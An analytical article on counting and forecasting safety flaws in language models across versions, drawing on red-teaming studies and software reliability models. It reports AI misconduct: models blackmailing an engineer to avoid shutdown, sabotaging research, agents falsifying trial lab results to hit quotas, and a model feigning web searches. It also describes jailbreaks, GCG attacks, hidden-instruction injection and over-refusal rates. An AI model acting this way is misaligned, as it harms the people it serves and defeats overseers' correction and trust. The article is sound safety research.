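Ten attacks with a similarity of 0.8 count as only 1.2 unrelated ones. A comparable adjustment could widen a growth model's confidence limits, but it would not show how many flaws there are in total.

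The total number of flaws may have no clear meaning. A program's faults are in a limited amount of code, but testers of a language model could define any number of prompt families. Because replies are partly random, a vast number of prompts may also have a small chance of producing a harmful reply. Hughes and colleagues suggest that enough attempts might eventually succeed with any request. If so, and if a single failure counts as a flaw, the number of flaws remaining depends mostly on how many requests testers can think of.

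A threshold can make the question more definite. Testers could count only the families that fail at least once in 1,000 attempts, using a fixed list of requests and a stated method for varying them. Lowering the threshold to one in a million could give a much larger total for the same model.

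## Retraining and new capabilities change the set of flaws

Developers usually run red teams to find flaws they can fix, and every fix changes the model. A programmer who repairs a crash edits only a few lines of code, but a language model's replies all depend on the same billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Training the model to handle a reported flaw may therefore also remove similar flaws that nobody has reported. It may instead suppress only the reported cases, or disturb unrelated replies.

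*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a repair closer to a software patch. Developers train a small prefix and attach it to the model without changing the original weights. In tests, the prefix cut the success rate of three kinds of jailbreak to zero. But the prefix influences every reply, so developers still need to check for side effects, as they would after retraining.

### Repairs that generalise

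Researchers can check whether a repair generalises by training on one kind of attack and testing on others. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) did this with a defence that adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another. GCG, in the table, is an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply. The over-refusal rate is how often the model refused requests it should have answered.

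| Harmful examples used in training | Attacks rejected | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| GCG attacks | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 10.1% |

Plain requests without jailbreak wording worked almost as well as all three kinds together, so the defence did not depend on having seen the attacks. A repair like this can remove many undiscovered flaws at once, which fixed-fault models do not allow for.

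Training a model to resist one attack does not always protect it against others. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) trained models of several sizes to resist GCG. The training also protected them against a weaker automated attack, but it did not effectively protect models of any size when the attack string came at the start of the prompt.

### Repairs that only suppress the reported cases

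*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix a flaw in its Claude models. In fictional tests, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged research to reach a goal. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on replies that avoided the misconduct. After training on about 30 million tokens (words or parts of words), the rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the replies also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with 85 million tokens it fell to about 1 percent.

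Training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misconduct in separate audits that used other situations. A dataset in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas did better in those audits. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice also improved the original test scores as much as training on the 85 million tokens of near-copies.

Anthropic also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the near-copies. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A red team that retested only the blackmail scenarios would have marked the flaw as fixed. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer overall.

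### Safeguards lost in harmless training

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular job. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned two small models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on school mathematics problems, film-review sentiment and computer code. This material was harmless, but attacks on the models succeeded more often afterwards.

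Filtering the training data for harmful content can't prevent this. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites evidence that harmless examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to do the most damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several proposed explanations. Safety training may mostly affect the first few words of a reply, or a small part of the weights, so a little further training can undo it. The model may also drift back towards the behaviour it learned from its much larger original training data.

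A customer who fine-tunes a model therefore can't rely on the developer's red-team record. Similarly, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that merging several add-ons can invalidate the safety assumptions under which developers tested each one.

### Regressions between versions

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) compared old and new models from nine product families. They gave each model 40 tasks in which it could meet a performance target by breaking a rule. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial could reach its quota by falsifying 25 patients' laboratory results. Each task had two wordings, and a panel of AI judges scored the agent's actions.

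The rate of serious violations fell in five model families and rose in four. Only two of the changes were too large to attribute to sampling error, and both were increases. The rate rose from 40.0 to 62.8 percent between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, and from 6.3 to 21.2 percent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. Violations became clearly less severe in three other families.

The types of flaw can change even more than the overall rate. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used an evolutionary search to attack four generations of Google's Gemma models. The search varied the attacks and kept the most effective one it found for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. The table gives the percentage of these attacks that produced a harmful reply.

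| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types of harm | 21 | 19 | 34 | 12 |
| Cybercrime | 70 | 47 | 83 | 2 |
| Misinformation | 7 | 17 | 80 | 53 |

Gemma 4 was the safest generation overall, but misinformation attacks worked on it about three times as often as on Gemma 2. All three runs of the search on Gemma 3 had higher success rates than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three runs per model are too few for statistical significance. The models also differ in size, and Gemma 3 was the first to accept images. Lightly retraining one model would probably change its flaws less.

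Closely related versions of a model can have different flaws. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-5.1 on tests of self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 but was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints.

Whether a new version looks safer also depends on the test. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models had steadily fewer violations. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested two generations of models on the same 726 text and image prompts, and attacks succeeded more often on the newer GPT and Claude models. Sometimes the test is wrong. OpenAI traced an apparent regression on hateful content in GPT-5.5 to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies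 allow.

### Capability in attack and defence

More capable models are better at attacking other models. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models on 50 harmful requests. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

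More capable targets were also harder to break. The attack success rate fell gradually as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, and rapidly once the target's score was higher. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, so capability was not the only influence. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human red teams will become less effective as models improve. If they are right, a discovery curve could flatten simply because the model had become more capable than the testers.

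It is less clear that greater capability improves defence for agents, which use tools and carry out tasks. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak tendency for more capable models to resist attack better, and chance could explain it (r = −0.31, P = 0.3). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found little or no consistent relationship between capability and resistance. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025), attacks succeeded more often against the more capable models. One possible reason is that an attack counts only if the agent completes a harmful task, and weak agents often fail at tasks of any kind. In *INFUSE* (2026), malicious instructions hidden in material that agents read succeeded 26.3 percent of the time against GPT-5, 8.4 percent against the smaller GPT-5-Nano and 12.6 percent against the newer GPT-5.4.

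New abilities also make new kinds of failure possible. A model that can only chat can't delete a customer's files. In GPT-5.1, OpenAI discovered "calculator hacking", a flaw possible only in a model with a web browser. The model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it as the only significant new type of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT conversations across the GPT-5 releases they studied.

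Safety training can lag behind such changes. Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail occurred largely because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests gave the model tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations substantially reduced the misconduct, even though the model did not need those tools to answer the requests.

### Changes outside the weights

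Developers can also change a model's flaws without retraining it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products with identical weights, but Fable 5 has extra filters that detect requests about areas such as hacking and biology. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5 percent of simple hacking tasks, compared with 57 percent for the older Opus 4.8. The difference can't be due to a lack of skill, because without the filters the same weights wrote working Firefox exploits in 88 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for Opus 4.8.

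The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer adds to each conversation, also affects how often a model fails. Without one, Fable 5 gave harmful replies to 3.1 percent of the harmful requests in Anthropic's tests. On the claude.ai website, which has its own system prompt, the rate was 1.5 percent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.01 to 0.49 percent. Similarly, OpenAI added a safeguard outside the model when GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor on sexual content.

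Anthropic says it updates prompts and filters on a different schedule from its models. In its apps, a request that triggers Fable 5's new filters goes to the latest Opus model instead. Releasing a new Opus could therefore change the flaws that Fable 5's users encounter, even if Fable 5 stays the same. One outside team needed five days to adapt a jailbreak for an earlier version of the filters to work on the final one. The adapted jailbreak is a new flaw if testers count prompts, but not if they count techniques.

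### Pooling two versions

Suppose version 1 of a model has 100 flaws, and testers find 80 and developers fix those 80. Retraining adds 60 flaws. An analyst who pools the data from both versions and assumes the total is still 100 will report that 20 flaws remain, when the actual number is 80.

The next table spreads this example over four months, with each flaw having a 55 percent chance of discovery per month.

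| Month | Version | Flaws at start of month | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 55 |
| 2 | 1 | 45 | 25 |
| 3 | 2 | 80 | 44 |
| 4 | 2 | 36 | 20 |

After two months, the Goel–Okumoto formula correctly estimates that 20 flaws remain and forecasts 11 discoveries in the third month. The testers find 44, and this early failure of the forecast should warn the analyst that the model has changed.

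If the analyst keeps pooling the data, the estimate becomes too high instead of too low. By the end of the fourth month, only 16 flaws remain. Treating each version as one period gives counts of 80 and 64, from which the two-period formula estimates that 256 remain. Fitting the four monthly counts gives an estimate of nearly 90. The new flaws kept the discovery rate high, so the flaws seem to be running out more slowly than they are.

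Real retraining may also remove some undiscovered flaws and fail to remove some reported ones. If U flaws were undiscovered and developers tried to fix F, the number in the new version is

(1 − g)U + rF + n

where g is the share of undiscovered flaws that the training also removes, r is the share of attempted fixes that fail, and n is the number of new flaws. With U = 20, F = 80, g = 0.5, r = 0.1 and n = 60, the new version has 78 flaws. If the fixes generalised equally well but all worked and added nothing, it would have 10, and the pooled estimate of 20 would be too high.

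### Remedies for changing versions

The simplest remedy is to restart the count with each version. In the example, this gives the right answer after month 4, but the team has no estimate during month 3, when it has only one count for the new version. If developers release a version every month, the team may never have an estimate. Williams and colleagues analysed four GPT-5 releases over about eight months, so a typical version lasted around two months. They also found rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one release than between neighbouring ones, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the system prompt. Restarting after every system prompt change would leave even less data for each count.

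Retesting all old findings on the new version measures r, the share of fixes that failed. Li and colleagues recommend their fixed scenarios for this kind of regression test. But retesting can't estimate the number of new flaws. When Mitra replayed attacks from the other generations on Gemma 3, only 4.5 to 6.7 percent produced harmful replies, while a fresh search reached 34 percent. A team that only replayed old attacks could have mistaken Gemma 3, the most vulnerable generation, for a fairly safe one.

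An old attack can also fail when developers haven't fixed the flaw behind it. Attacks evolved against the later Gemma models also did badly on Gemma 1, succeeding 4.7 to 7.9 percent of the time, even though developers could not have patched Gemma 1 against attacks that did not yet exist. Many attacks fit one model's quirks, so testers should try variations of each old attack as well as the original wording.

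Another remedy is to date each flaw to the version that introduced it, as Ozment and Schechter did with OpenBSD's source code. Testers can run each new finding on saved copies of earlier versions. This would separate the 60 new flaws in the example from the 20 old ones, and a separate curve could then be fitted to the old ones. But an attack tailored to version 2 may fail on version 1 even if version 1 has the same underlying weakness, which would make old flaws look new. A fair test would let testers spend about as much effort adapting the attack to the earlier version as they spent on the later one.

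Some flaws also disappear and return, so they have no single date of introduction. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracked security weaknesses in code written by successive models. Two types of weakness were common in almost every model. But on six of the 16 types examined in detail, the middle of three generations of Alibaba's flagship Qwen models was clearly the worst, and the newest recovered. Comparing only the first and last generations would have missed this.

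The remaining option is a growth model with a changing total, like those for software that gains new code. It could include g, r and n for each release, but the discovery record alone can't separate them, because a higher n and a lower g both leave more flaws to find. A team can measure r by retesting. To estimate g, it could leave some known flaws out of the training data and check whether they disappear anyway. If 10 of 20 such flaws disappeared, the estimate of g would be 0.5, with 95 percent confidence limits of about 0.27 and 0.73. However, the undiscovered flaws may respond differently, especially if they were missed because they are unlike the known ones.

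### How much past versions can help

Successive versions often share training data, methods and weaknesses, so discarding all earlier results seems wasteful. Williams and colleagues tested this argument most directly. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 types of misbehaviour to forecast how often each would occur after release. They then compared the forecasts with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

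They also tried assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous version. Compared with this assumption, the simulated conversations gave a better forecast for only 11 of the 20 types and had no advantage in the overall score. The simulation did better on eight of the 11 types whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but on only three of the other nine. Past rates are therefore a good starting point when little has changed, but detecting the changes that matter most requires testing the new model.

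Old conversations can help predict a new model's flaws even when old flaw rates might not. In 64 percent of comparisons, forecasts based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024 correctly predicted which of two newer models would misbehave less. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44 with these conversations and 1.75 with recent ones. Replaying conversations would also have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. But the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real environment closely enough.

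These results concern how often known types of misbehaviour occur in ordinary use. They do not show that the number of undiscovered flaws carries over from one version to the next, and Mitra's results suggest that successful attacks often don't carry over. To justify pooling, analysts would need records from many releases in which g, r and n stayed fairly steady. They could then forecast the discoveries in each new version with and without the earlier data, and compare the prequential likelihoods. If the earlier data consistently improved the forecasts, pooling would be reasonable for similar releases but still risky after a major change in what the model can do. Williams and colleagues give the same warning about their own method, because conversations with a model that lacked a tool may never lead the new model to use it.
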